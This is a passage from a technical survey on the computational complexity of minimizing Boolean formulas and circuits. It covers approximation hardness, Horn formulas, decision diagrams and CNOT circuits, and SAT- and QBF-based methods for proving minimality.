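The ratio is now some small power of n. Feeding each input of W from a separate copy of W increases it. If W needs at least h active inputs, the composed circuit needs at least h². With t levels, the thresholds g and h become gᵗ and hᵗ, while the size of the circuit is at most |R|ᵗ times that of W, so the original size of W matters less as t grows. The ratio then depends mainly on how small g is compared with |R|, and dispersers by Amnon Ta-Shma, Umans and David Zuckerman make g small enough for a gap of n^(1−ε).

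### How a larger instance weakens the factor

The reduction from Shortest Implicant Core to Min DNF turns an implicant with K literals into a DNF with m(K + 1) terms, so it preserves the ratio between yes-cases and no-cases up to a factor of two. But its output is much larger than its input. If the input has size n, multiplying out D ∧ ¬C can give m = n² terms. Each of the m copies then needs a term for each of up to n literals in C, which makes about n³ terms of roughly log n literals each.

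Let N ≈ n³ be the size of the new DNF. The gap is still about n^(1−ε), but this is only N^(1/3−ε/3) in terms of the new size. For n = 1,000, the gap is nearly 1,000, but the DNF has more than a billion literals. Irredundant needs no factor ¬C, so m is at most n, the output has size about n², and the exponent is 1/2.

The 2009 improvement for Min DNF came from shorter terms. In 2008, Schaefer and Umans had already listed the exponent 1/3 when n is the number of terms, but only 1/4 when n is the number of literals. The markers z₁, …, z₂ᵣ that Dick and Umans use add only about log n literals to each term, which makes the two measures nearly the same.

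The construction also shows that deciding whether a given DNF has at most twice as many terms as necessary is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Without the amplification step, every implicant inside C contains at least half of C in a no-instance. The DNF E that the reduction produces has m(|C| + 1) terms, which is less than twice the minimum in a no-instance and many times the minimum in a yes-instance. The corresponding statement for exact minimality in literals is still a conjecture.

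### An algorithm that matches the lower bound

Dick and Umans found an approximation algorithm that is as good as the hardness result allows for one version of Irredundant. In this version, the goal is to minimize the number of literals, and the given DNF φ must depend on all its variables. The algorithm is randomized and uses an NP oracle. Let n be the size of φ, and let R now be the number of its variables.

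If φ depends on R ≥ √n variables, the algorithm returns φ unchanged. Every equivalent formula contains all R variables, so it has size at least √n, and φ is within a factor √n of the minimum. A certificate for this bound lists, for each of the R variables, one assignment on which switching that variable changes the output.

*Few variables.* If R < √n, the problem can be treated as a covering problem. The elements are the assignments that make φ true, the sets are the terms, and each term's weight is its number of literals. The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the term with the fewest literals per newly covered assignment, until the oracle confirms that every such assignment is covered.

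There may be exponentially many assignments, so the algorithm can't count the newly covered ones directly, but it can estimate their number within a constant factor a. One way is to impose random parity conditions, each of which eliminates about half of the remaining assignments, and use the oracle to detect when none is left. If about 20 conditions are needed to eliminate them all, there were about 2²⁰ assignments.

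To bound the result, divide the cost of each chosen term equally among the assignments it newly covers. Let OPT be the smallest possible number of literals. When j assignments are still uncovered, the terms of an optimal solution cover them all for OPT literals, so some term costs at most OPT/j per new assignment. With estimation errors, the greedy choice costs at most a² · OPT/j. If φ is true on M assignments, the total is at most

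a² · OPT · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≤ a² · OPT · (1 + ln M).

Since M ≤ 2ᴿ, ln M is less than R and therefore less than √n. The algorithm stays within a constant times √n in both cases. For a DNF with a million literals and 500 variables, ln M is at most 347.

So the exponent 1/2 is exact for this problem, unless the hierarchy collapses. Dick and Umans call this somewhat surprising, since it had been natural to conjecture that n^(1−ε) was the right factor for all these problems. This also means that closing the remaining gap for Min DNF may take a better algorithm as well as a tighter reduction. The greedy method doesn't carry over directly, because Irredundant comes with a list of permitted terms, whereas Min DNF allows any implicant as a term, and there can be exponentially many.

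### What is missing for formulas of any shape

In 2008, Schaefer and Umans listed no approximation result for MEE. The Turing reduction in Buchfuhrer's thesis gives no useful gap. If the smallest cover has κ members, the intended formula has weighted size 4u + 2n + 1 + k + κ, and changing κ can change this by at most n. But the DNF D has to cover by itself almost every assignment on which all the x's are true, so it depends on every v, and each v weighs n + 1. With 100 v's, u is more than 100n, so the difference between a tiny cover and one with all n members is less than a quarter of a percent of the formula's size.

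Jaakkola doesn't state a gap for the 2026 reduction, but a small one follows from the weights. The formula φ and its weights don't depend on k. If the smallest cover has κ of the n sets, the minimum lies between (8n + 2 + κ)W and (8n + 3 + κ)W. When the reduction starts from disperser instances, the smallest cover has either a tiny fraction of the sets or at least half of them. With n = 1,000 and covers of 10 or 500 sets, the minimum is below 8,013W in the yes-case and at least 8,502W in the no-case, a difference of about 6%. As n grows, the ratio approaches 8.5/8, so MEE is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within any constant factor below 17/16.

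Dispersers in which 2ᵏ left vertices reach almost all of R, instead of half, push the gap toward 9/8. Lowering the weight M of q and r from about 3nW to nW widens the gap further, because the cover makes up a larger part of the total. M has to be large only to rule out a third occurrence of q or r. Since the tags always weigh at least 2nW, a formula with three such occurrences weighs at least 3M + 2nW. This exceeds the bound 2M + (2n + k)W + b whenever M > kW + b, and M = nW is enough for every k < n.

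With M = nW, the minimum lies between (4n + κ)W and (4n + 1 + κ)W. For n = 1,000 and covers of 10 or 990 sets, it is below 4,011W in the yes-case and at least 4,990W in the no-case, which is about 24% more. MEE is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within any constant factor below 5/4. The reduction can't prove hardness for a larger factor with these weights, because φ is never more than about a quarter above the minimum. Joining independent copies of φ by OR doesn't increase the ratio, since it multiplies both minima by the same number.

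On these instances, a factor of about 5/4 is easy to certify by listing assignments that show that r, ¬q and both signs of every tag must occur. The same method applies to any formula. If a formula has 3,000 literals and depends on 1,000 variables, one assignment per variable certifies that it is within a factor of three of the minimum. The method gives only a weak guarantee when a formula repeats the same few variables many times.

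As of December 2026, no stronger second-level hardness result for general formulas seems to have appeared. So there may be a polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT oracle that always finds an equivalent formula at most twice as large as the smallest.

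## For which kinds of formula is a smaller equivalent easy to confirm?

For some kinds of formula, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide equivalence. A smaller equivalent is then a certificate by itself, because a checker can compare it with the original and count its literals. The minimization problem no longer needs a "for all" quantifier, so it drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, or even to P if a smaller equivalent can also be found in polynomial time.

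This works only if the checker can handle both the given formula and the smallest equivalent one. Čepek and Gurský, in *On the Gap between the Complexity of SAT and Minimization*, list conditions that guarantee this for classes of formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF is an AND of clauses, which are ORs of literals. Negating a CNF gives a DNF of the same size, so the results on Min DNF carry over to CNFs.

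- *Satisfiability:* a polynomial-time algorithm decides it for every formula in the class.
- *Substitution:* fixing the values of some variables leaves a formula in the class.
- *Prime clauses:* if a function has a formula in the class, the class also contains every CNF for it in which no clause has a superfluous literal.

A formula φ implies a clause C exactly if φ becomes unsatisfiable when all the literals of C are set to false. The formula left after setting them is still in the class. Two CNFs are equivalent if each implies every clause of the other, so equivalence can be checked with one satisfiability test per clause. Removing superfluous literals from a smallest CNF doesn't make it larger, so the search can be limited to formulas in the class.

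### Horn formulas

A Horn formula is a CNF in which every clause has at most one literal without a NOT. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c is the rule "if a and b, then c", and ¬a ∨ ¬b forbids a and b from both being true. An algorithm can decide satisfiability by starting with every variable false and making a variable true only when a rule forces it. If the resulting assignment violates a prohibition, the formula is unsatisfiable, because every satisfying assignment must make the forced variables true. Otherwise the assignment satisfies the formula.

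Horn formulas meet all the conditions, so minimizing them is in NP. It is also NP-complete, whether one counts clauses or literals. David Maier gave the first hardness proof in 1980, in a paper on relational databases that used a slightly different measure. For clauses, there is a short reduction from set cover. Take a variable eⱼ for each element, a variable sᵢ for each set, and one more variable t. Assume that every element is in some set and no set contains all the elements. The rules are:

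- sᵢ → eⱼ, whenever set i contains element j;
- e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₙ → sᵢ, for every set i;
- t → sᵢ, for every set i.

If some of the sets form a cover, one can delete the rule t → sᵢ for every set outside the cover. From t, the remaining rules force the sets in the cover, those sets force all the elements, and the elements force the other sets.

No other change reduces the number of clauses. When t is false, the formula must still derive elements from sets and sets from elements. No incomplete collection of elements forces anything new, so deriving eⱼ from sᵢ takes a clause that concludes eⱼ from sᵢ and perhaps some elements. Each such pair needs its own clause, and each sᵢ also needs a clause that concludes it from the elements. The conclusions of the clauses with t as a premise must together force everything else, and replacing each element among these conclusions with a set that contains it gives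 a cover. With m sets of total size L and a smallest cover of κ sets, the minimum is therefore exactly L + m + κ clauses.

For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the formula has 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 clauses and the minimum is 11, because the first and last sets form a cover. We can confirm that the shorter formula is equivalent by following the rules. Confirming that 11 is the minimum requires showing that no smaller cover exists, and in general there is no short certificate for this unless NP = coNP.

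### When the search is easy too

The construction relies on cycles in the graph that has an arrow from each premise of a rule to its conclusion, since sets force elements and elements force sets. When a formula's graph has no cycle, deleting superfluous literals and clauses always leads to the unique smallest formula. Čepek and Gurský credit Peter Hammer and Alexander Kogan with showing this in 1992.

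Cycles don't make minimization hard when each clause has two literals. The clause a ∨ b amounts to two arrows, ¬a → b and ¬b → a. Literals on a common cycle are equivalent, and a single cycle through them expresses this with the fewest arrows. After merging them, an algorithm removes every arrow that a longer path makes redundant. For example, the negation of the DNF χ in the section on certificates consists of the four rules x → y, y → x, x → z and z → x. None of them can be deleted, but the cycle x → y → z → x is equivalent and needs only three. Both satisfiability and minimization take polynomial time for these formulas.

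*Monotone DNFs* contain no NOTs. Let T be a prime implicant of such a DNF, and make the variables in T true and all others false. Some term of the DNF must then be true, so all its variables are in T, and since T is prime, the term is T itself. So a monotone DNF lists all its prime implicants. Every equivalent DNF needs a separate term for each, so deleting every term that contains another one gives the minimum. Judy Goldsmith, Matthias Hagen and Martin Mundhenk proved in 2008 that an algorithm can do this with only logarithmic working memory.

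*Systems of XOR equations.* An equation such as x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 1 fixes the parity of some variables. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor point out that each equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones halves the number of solutions. A solvable system of k equations on n variables with no redundant equations therefore has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ solutions. Equivalent systems without redundant equations must then have the same number of equations, so deleting redundant equations one by one gives a smallest equivalent system.

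Small changes to the permitted clauses can make the search hard again. If x ∨ y is the only permitted shape, deleting duplicates minimizes the number of clauses. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor also permit x ∨ (y ∧ z) and x ∨ (y ∧ z ∧ w), so that one clause can replace up to three two-literal clauses that share x. If a formula has a clause x ∨ y for every edge between vertices x and y in a graph with three edges at every vertex, the minimum number of clauses becomes the size of the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, which is NP-hard to find. The function is unchanged and equivalence is as easy to check as before, so all the difficulty is in expressing the same conditions with fewer clauses.

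### The gap between satisfiability and minimization

Čepek and Gurský compare the levels of satisfiability and minimization in the polynomial hierarchy, counting P as level zero. Minimization is exactly one level above satisfiability for both general CNFs and Horn formulas.

| CNFs | Satisfiability | Equivalence | Minimization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | one level |
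| Horn | in P | in P | NP-complete | one level |
| monotone, or two literals per clause | in P | in P | in P | none |
| matched | always satisfiable | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | two levels |

A CNF is matched if one can assign to each clause a variable that occurs in it, using no variable twice. Setting each of these variables to the value that makes its clause true satisfies the formula, so every matched formula is satisfiable. But matched formulas fail the substitution condition. For example, (x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) is matched, but setting x to false leaves three clauses on two variables, which is not matched.

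This failure makes equivalence hard to decide. Take any CNF with clauses C₁, …, Cₘ and add a new variable wᵢ to each clause Cᵢ. The result is matched. Setting every wᵢ to false restores the original CNF, so the new formula implies w₁ ∨ … ∨ wₘ if and only if the original is unsatisfiable. Adding w₁ ∨ … ∨ wₘ as another clause therefore leaves the function unchanged in exactly that case. The longer formula is matched too, since the new clause can be matched to w₁ and the first clause to one of its old variables.

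For minimization, Čepek and Gurský needed only small changes to Umans's proof. In the version that counts literals, each marked term contains all the marker variables except one, so each term can already be assigned its own variable, the marker after the one it lacks. Easy satisfiability therefore does not guarantee that a smaller formula is easy to confirm, because confirming it depends on how easy equivalence is to test.

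### Ordered decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a function as a flowchart. Each internal node tests one variable and has an outgoing edge for each of the variable's two values. Every path tests the variables in the same order, possibly skipping some, and ends at 0 or 1. The diagram's size is the number of internal nodes.

An OBDD is easy to minimize if its variable order is fixed. Sieling gives two rules that suffice in *On the Existence of Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes for OBDD Minimization*: delete a node if both its edges lead to the same place, and merge two nodes if they test the same variable and have the same successors. The result is unique, so two diagrams with the same order are equivalent exactly when they reduce to the same diagram.

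The order in which variables are tested can greatly affect the number of nodes. For (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (x₂₀ ∧ y₂₀), testing x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on takes 40 nodes, while testing all the x's first takes 2,097,150, because each combination of x values leaves a different condition on the y's.

Bollig and Wegener proved in *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete* (1996) that deciding whether some variable order gives a diagram with at most s nodes is NP-complete. The order is the certificate. A checker builds the new diagram from the top, uses the equivalence test to see which partial assignments leave the same function, and stops if it needs more than s nodes. Sieling showed in *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization* (1998) that approximating the minimum size within any constant factor is also hard unless P = NP.

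These results assume the function is given as an OBDD. Converting a formula into an OBDD can increase its size exponentially, so, as with truth tables, the easy equivalence check may require a much longer input.

### CNOT circuits

Equivalence is even simpler for circuits of CNOT gates, a basic operation in quantum computing. On ordinary bits, a CNOT gate replaces one bit, the target, by the XOR of itself and another bit, the control. Three such gates swap two bits:

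(x, y) → (x, x ⊕ y) → (y, x ⊕ y) → (y, x).

Each output of a CNOT circuit with n inputs is the XOR of some of those inputs, so an n × n matrix of zeros and ones describes what the circuit computes. Two CNOT circuits are equivalent if and only if their matrices are equal.

Gates on separate wires can operate at the same time in one layer, and a circuit's depth is its number of layers. *On the Complexity of Minimal CNOT Circuit Synthesis* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides in about n² steps whether two layers are enough for a given matrix, and proves that the same question for three layers is NP-complete. Since every no-instance of the three-layer question needs at least four layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum depth within a factor below 4/3 unless P = NP.

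With two layers, each wire takes part in at most two gates, so the gates link the wires into paths and cycles, which an algorithm can process one at a time. With three layers, the circuit can encode a coloring problem on a bipartite graph, whose vertices form two groups with edges only between the groups. Some edges already have one of three colors, and the task is to color the rest so that edges with a common vertex differ. Qin and colleagues turn edges into gates and colors into layers. Since a wire can take part in only one gate per layer, gates that share a wire need different layers. The colors given in advance are essential, because without them a bipartite graph with at most three edges per vertex always has such a coloring. The construction enforces them with groups of four wires that work correctly only if a certain gate is in the right layer.

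As with formulas, the proof must rule out every other circuit that computes the same matrix, including those that combine inputs in unexpected ways. GPT-6.1-Sol, which presumably also found Jaakkola's proof, helped develop the argument. In 2026, two other groups showed that minimizing the number of gates instead of the depth is also NP-hard.

### Restricting the connectives

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor also classified formulas by their connectives. They fix a finite set of connectives and allow only those in the given formula and its smaller equivalents. Minimization is in P if the set contains only ORs, only ANDs or only XORs, with constants allowed in each case. NOT counts as an XOR because ¬x = x ⊕ 1. For every other set, minimization is coNP-hard. The same division holds for circuits.

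In the easy cases, a constant and the list of variables that affect the output determine the function. For ORs and XORs, evaluating the formula with all variables false, and then with each variable true in turn, reveals both. ANDs work the same way with true and false exchanged. CNOT circuits also compute only XORs, but their n outputs must share n wires, whereas these formulas and circuits have a single output.

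In the classification given by the survey by Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues (2026), equivalence is coNP-complete for exactly the sets of connectives that make minimization coNP-hard. So unless NP = coNP, no choice of connectives makes minimization NP-complete, as it is for Horn formulas. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor left open how far above coNP the hard cases are, and the 2026 survey still gives only the coNP lower bound.

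One of the hard sets contains only AND and OR. Monotone DNFs are easy to minimize, but monotone formulas that alternate ANDs and ORs freely are not, even though setting every variable to true satisfies all of them. The reduction from equivalence in the section on formulas of any depth still works, because it adds no NOTs.

### One candidate, but hard to check

Goldsmith, Hagen and Mundhenk studied the related question of whether a given monotone formula of any shape has an equivalent DNF of size at most k. The smallest DNF is again the OR of all prime implicants, so there is only one candidate, but it can be exponentially longer than the formula. For instance, (a₁ ∨ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₙ ∨ bₙ) has 2ⁿ prime implicants.

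They proved the problem complete for PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of the possible certificates are valid. PP is probably much larger than Σ₂ᵖ, since Seinosuke Toda proved that polynomial-time algorithms with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. But if the input gives k in unary, as a string of k marks, the problem is in coNP.

The pairs pᵢ and qᵢ from the section on DNFs explain both results, with size measured in terms. Let φ be a formula on n ≥ 2 variables, let φ\* again be φ with pᵢ in place of xᵢ and qᵢ in place of ¬xᵢ, and form the monotone formula

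F = p₁q₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙqₙ ∨ [φ\* ∧ (p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ qₙ)].

The n terms pᵢqᵢ are prime implicants. Every other prime implicant contains exactly one literal from each pair and corresponds to an assignment that satisfies φ. If φ has N satisfying assignments, the smallest DNF for F therefore has n + N terms, and deciding whether it has at most k terms amounts to counting satisfying assignments. In binary, a k of about 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits, so a list of k + 1 prime implicants can be far longer than the input. In unary, the input is at least k symbols long, so such a list is short enough to be a certificate for "no". We can check each prime implicant by evaluating F with only the variables of the term true, then again with each of them switched to false in turn. The unary problem is still coNP-complete, because for k = n the answer is "yes" exactly if φ is unsatisfiable.

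In this unary problem, all the difficulty is in checking. A short list of prime implicants proves that no DNF with k terms exists, but a correct DNF with k terms may have no short proof that it is correct. For Horn formulas, OBDDs and CNOT circuits, the difficulty is in searching. A smaller equivalent is easy to confirm, but when none exists, there may be no short proof of that. In Min DNF, both searching and checking are difficult.

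## How is minimality proved in practice?

To show that ψ is a smallest formula equivalent to φ, one has to prove that the two are equivalent and that no smaller formula is equivalent to φ. Software handles equivalence proofs well even for large designs. For circuits, proving that no smaller equivalent exists usually becomes infeasible beyond about ten gates.

### Equivalence and proof logs

Engineers check whether two circuits are equivalent by joining them into a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and the miter's output is true exactly when their outputs differ. A SAT solver then looks for an assignment that makes the miter's output true. Feldman, de Kleer and Matei note in *Design Space Exploration as Quantified Satisfaction* (2019) that this check is coNP-hard but often easy in practice.

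The solver works on clauses, which are built by giving every gate its own variable. It guesses values for some variables and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the guesses responsible. Each derivation consists of resolution steps, which infer A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x. If the solver derives the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies, the two circuits never differ.

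The formulas φ = xy ∨ ¬xz ∨ yz and ψ = xy ∨ ¬xz, the first example in the section on certificates, can differ only where yz is true and both xy and ¬xz are false. As clauses, these conditions are y, z, ¬x ∨ ¬y and x ∨ ¬z. The first and third give ¬x, the second and fourth give x, and together these give the empty clause. This proves the formulas equivalent in three steps, without checking all eight rows of the truth table.

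A solver can write its derived clauses to a log, and a much simpler program can check that each one follows from the clauses before it, so nobody has to trust the solver. But the log may be enormous. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Common log formats also allow definitions of new variables, which make short proofs of this statement possible. Still, every proof system needs long proofs for some statements, unless NP = coNP.

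### Prime implicants, then a cover

The classic way to prove that a DNF is minimal is the Quine–McCluskey procedure from the 1950s. It lists all the function's prime implicants and then finds a smallest set of them that covers every assignment on which the function is true.

To find them, start with one full-length term for each true row of the truth table. Whenever two terms differ only in the sign of one variable, merge them by dropping that variable. The terms that can't merge any further are the prime implicants. For the function that is true unless x, y and z are all equal, this gives:

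| Prime implicant | Assignments it covers (xyz) |
|---|---|
| x¬y | 100, 101 |
| ¬xy | 010, 011 |
| y¬z | 010, 110 |
| ¬yz | 001, 101 |
| x¬z | 100, 110 |
| ¬xz | 001, 011 |

The formula must cover six assignments and each term can cover at most two, so the three-term formula found earlier, x¬y ∨ y¬z ∨ ¬xz, has the fewest possible terms.

Both stages can take exponential time. *SAT-Based Formula Simplification*, by Ignatiev, Previti and Marques-Silva, uses SAT-based tools for both, which avoids writing out the truth table. Let F be the original formula and P the OR of some of its prime implicants. P always implies F, so the two are equivalent exactly when F ∧ ¬P is unsatisfiable. Since ¬P is an AND of clauses, one for each selected prime implicant, the task is to find the fewest such clauses that together contradict F. Weighting each clause by its length minimizes the number of literals instead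 of the number of terms.

They tested the method with a limit of one hour per formula. On 4,815 formulas from circuit decomposition, it finished 4,744, while a combination of the established tools ABC and Espresso finished 4,748. On 83 formulas about quasigroups (a kind of algebraic structure), with 252 or 360 variables each, it finished 63, while the established tools finished none. So proving a DNF minimal can be feasible with hundreds of variables, if the prime implicants are manageable.

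For DNF inputs, Ignatiev and colleagues describe a faster variant that requires each input term to lie within a single chosen prime implicant. This can miss the minimum, because several prime implicants may cover a term jointly. Given x¬y ∨ ¬xy ∨ x¬z ∨ ¬xz, the variant would keep all four terms, although the function has a three-term DNF.

### Points that need separate terms

Readers can accept a completed search as proof only if they trust the program or check its log. Sometimes there is a short certificate, such as a set of m true assignments of which no two are covered by the same implicant. Every equivalent DNF then needs at least m terms.

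In the example, the assignments 100, 010 and 001 have this property. The first two agree only on z = 0, so a term that is true on both can contain no literal except ¬z. Such a term is also true on 000, where the function is false. The same assignment 000 rules out the other two pairs. Four assignments are therefore enough to prove that every DNF for the function needs at least three terms, including DNFs that can't be obtained by deleting parts of the given one.

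In general, the certificate consists of m true assignments and, for each pair of them, a false assignment that agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. For CNFs, true and false assignments swap roles, and clauses replace terms. Hellerstein and Kletenik (2013), in *On the gap between ess(f) and cnf_size(f)*, study the largest m for which such a certificate exists, a quantity that Čepek and colleagues had introduced. For monotone functions it equals the minimum number of clauses, but in general it can be far below that minimum.

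An example with three variables shows why. Suppose a function must be true when exactly two of x, y and z are true, must be false when none is, and can take either value otherwise. The term x is true on 110 and 101, y on 110 and 011, and z on 101 and 011. Any two of the three required assignments can therefore share a term, so the certificate proves only that one term is necessary. But a term that is true on all three has no literals, so it is also true on 000. The minimum is therefore two terms, as in x ∨ y.

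Hellerstein and Kletenik use the same pattern with m variables, where a term can handle any two of the m required assignments but never three. They then convert the free outputs into fixed ones with a version of Gimpel's construction. For m = 100, this gives a function of 203 variables whose smallest DNF has 252,501 terms, while the best certificate of this kind proves that 9,902 are necessary. With a more compact encoding, the ratio of the two numbers is exponential in the number of variables. For Horn functions, they construct examples where the ratio grows like √n and show that it can't grow faster than n.

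Short certificates can't always come close to the true minimum unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so some failure was to be expected. Hellerstein and Kletenik's constructions show the gap without any assumption about complexity classes.

They also suggest a stronger certificate, a set of assignments no k of which can share a term. Each term then covers at most k − 1 of them, so the number of terms is at least the size of the set divided by k − 1. In the three-variable example, k = 3 gives 3/2, which rounds up to the correct answer of two. This certificate needs a false assignment for every k members of the set instead of for every pair.

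Decomposing the function can also strengthen the argument. Suppose some true assignments fall into groups such that no implicant covers members of two groups. Each term then covers members of at most one group, so adding up the minimum numbers of terms required to cover each group gives a lower bound for the whole function. The original certificate is the case in which every group has one member.

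For example, let A and B be functions on separate variables, neither of them constant, and let w be a new variable. The smallest DNF for

(w ∧ A) ∨ (¬w ∧ B)

has exactly as many terms as the smallest DNFs for A and B together. To prove this, fix an assignment a that makes A false and an assignment b that makes B false. The first group sets w to true, uses b for the variables of B and makes A true. The second sets w to false, uses a for the variables of A and makes B true. A term that covers a member of each group can't mention w. It therefore stays true if one switches w to false in the member of the first group, but there the output is B at b, which is false. So no implicant covers both. The terms that cover the first group become a DNF for A once one fixes w and b, and the second group works the same way for B. If A and B have ten variables each, two searches over about a thousand rows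 replace one over two million. Swapping true with false and terms with clauses gives the same method for CNFs.

### Exact synthesis

Prime implicants and these certificates are of little help with circuits or with formulas of arbitrary shape, for which the standard method is exact synthesis. This method gives a solver a set of clauses that is satisfiable exactly when some circuit with r gates computes the target function. Some variables record which earlier gates or inputs feed each gate and which function the gate computes. Others record the value of every gate on every row of the truth table. The clauses make these values consistent with the circuit and make its output match the target function. The same method searches for formulas if each gate's output may be used only once.

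If the solver finds a circuit with r gates and proves that none exists with r − 1, the minimum is r, provided the encoding allows idle gates. Many encodings forbid idle gates because this speeds up the search. *Leveraged Learning* (2026), for instance, requires every gate to feed another gate or an output and no two gates to compute the same function. Under such rules, there might be a valid circuit with r − 2 gates but none with r − 1, so the solver has to rule out every smaller number separately, as it did in that paper.

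A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) can express the same question more briefly, because it may contain "there is" and "for all":

there is a circuit such that for all inputs there are gate values that are consistent and give the right output.

The last "there is" involves no choice, since the circuit and the inputs determine the gate values. For ten gates and 16 inputs, the row-by-row encoding needs 655,360 variables for gate values, and the QBF needs ten. The target can be a circuit instead of a truth table.

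Feldman and colleagues use this method with one gate, then two, and so on. They reduced a textbook circuit for subtracting binary digits from seven gates to five. They point out that formally proving minimality would require proving the algorithm correct, and saving and checking a refutation for every smaller size.

### Adding counterexamples one at a time

The row-by-row encoding often contains far more rows than are necessary for a refutation. Another method starts with no rows and alternates between two SAT problems. The first is to find a candidate of the permitted size that is correct on all the rows collected so far. The second is to find an assignment on which that candidate differs from the target. If there is one, the method adds it to the collection and repeats.

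The loop ends when either a candidate passes the second check or no candidate fits the collected rows. If none fits, those rows and the solver's refutation together prove the lower bound.

Here is a possible run for "if x then y, otherwise z", with formulas of size at most 3 as candidates:

| Candidate | Differs from the target at (xyz) | Correct output there |
|---|---|---|
| xy ∨ z | 101 | 0 |
| ¬xz ∨ y | 010 | 0 |
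| xy | 001 | 1 |
| ¬xz | 110 | 1 |

After four rounds, no candidate is left. Changing (y, z) from (1, 0) to (0, 1) must change the output from 0 to 1 when x is false and from 1 to 0 when x is true. The formula must therefore contain both x and ¬x, unless y and z each occur with both signs, which already takes four literals. A three-literal formula containing x and ¬x has room for only one more literal, and a single literal can't raise the output in one case and lower it in the other. These four rows, half of the truth table, are enough to prove that the minimum is 4.

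On large functions the saving can be much greater, but this isn't guaranteed. Some QBF solvers already work in a similar way. In their paper on the circuit minimizer eSLIM, Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider (2024) suggest adding constraints whenever a replacement turns out to change the function, because generating them all in advance can take too much computation.

### Brute force, SAT and QBF compared

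In *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers*, Calò and Levy compared three programs on formulas of any shape. The first goes through all formulas in order of size and tests each on every assignment. The second goes through the same list but tests equivalence with a SAT solver. The third uses a QBF solver for the entire search. For each size s from 1 to 20, counting both connectives and variables, they generated 100 random formulas on about √s variables.

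The QBF program was much faster than the brute-force and SAT programs. All three minimized most formulas in less than a second, but a few formulas were so hard that brute force and SAT averaged about an hour near size 20. The averages exclude runs that hit the 20,000-second limit. Running time depended mainly on the size of the minimal formula, which averaged a little over 4 for formulas of size 20.

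The fastest program doesn't strictly prove minimality, however. To keep the QBF small, Calò and Levy limited the depth of the candidates to log₂ of their size plus one. They found that this gave the same sizes as the other two programs, but did not prove that it always does. In fact it can fail. The formula

x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ (x₄ ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆))))

has 11 symbols and depth 5, while the limit for 11 symbols is about 4.5, and no equivalent formula of the same size is shallower. The random formulas had too few variables to include this example.

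In *Circuit Minimization with QBF-Based Exact Synthesis*, Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider (2023) compared the encodings on circuits. For four-input functions, QBF took about ten times as long as SAT on average. For five-input functions, QBF took three times as long on average but was three times faster on the hardest function.

They mainly used QBF to shrink large circuits piece by piece. The program picks a small group of gates and looks for a smaller replacement that leaves the function of the whole circuit unchanged. The replacement doesn't have to compute the same function as the old group, because some input combinations may never reach it and some of its outputs may not affect the rest of the circuit. On 100 functions from a 2022 programming contest, ten one-hour rounds removed 24.3% of the gates on average, compared with 8.4% when every replacement had to be equivalent to the group it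 replaced. The 2024 version first computes the permissible outputs of a group and then uses a SAT solver. On the 2023 contest functions, it removed 11.75% of the gates, against 9.51% with QBF.

Such a program can't show that the whole circuit is minimal, even if it proves every replacement optimal. For example, one benchmark circuit converts integers to floating-point numbers. Its best known version, using gates with up to six inputs, had 34 gates in 2016 and 24 from 2020 to 2022. The 2023 program found a version with 19 gates after 48 hours, and the 2024 program found one with 18. The circuit has only 11 inputs, so anyone can check that a candidate is correct by testing all 2,048 rows of the truth table, but the method gives no evidence that 17 gates are too few.

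### How large are the proved minima?

In both papers, Reichl and colleagues put the general limit of exact synthesis at about ten gates. Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin (2021) report in *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* that finding a circuit of size seven is almost instant, but searching for one of size thirteen may take more than a week.

For functions with few inputs, researchers have complete tables. The 65,536 functions of four inputs fall into 222 classes if we ignore input order and negations of the inputs or output. *Leveraged Learning* reports proved minima for all of them in circuits of two-input ANDs with free NOTs. The two hardest classes need 10 gates. The more than four billion functions of five inputs fall into 616,126 classes. cp4space's *Five-input Boolean circuits* (2019) describes a program Donald Knuth wrote in 2005 to search exhaustively for their smallest circuits.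 Haaswijk, Testa and colleagues did the same for gates with three inputs in *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis*, using SAT solvers in parallel. But for circuits of ANDs and NOTs, the SAT-based results in *The Unit Gap* (2026) are complete for five inputs only up to 4 gates.

For formulas, *Minimal Boolean Formulas* gives the minimum number of operators for every function of up to four variables. The largest is 15.

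A proof by hand can handle much larger circuits if the function has a simple structure. The smallest circuits for parity, described in the section on circuits, have three gates for every variable after the first, or 297 for 100 variables. The lower bound follows by induction, because fixing one input always allows one to remove at least three gates and leaves the parity of the other inputs, or its negation. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, turned this proof into an efficient algorithm that takes any circuit with fewer gates and finds an input on which it fails to compute parity. They add that current open-source design tools can prove lower bounds only by exhaustive search.

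### When a SAT solver is enough

A general polynomial-time translation of minimization into SAT would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so de Haan and Szeider examined which features of an instance, when small, make a translation possible.

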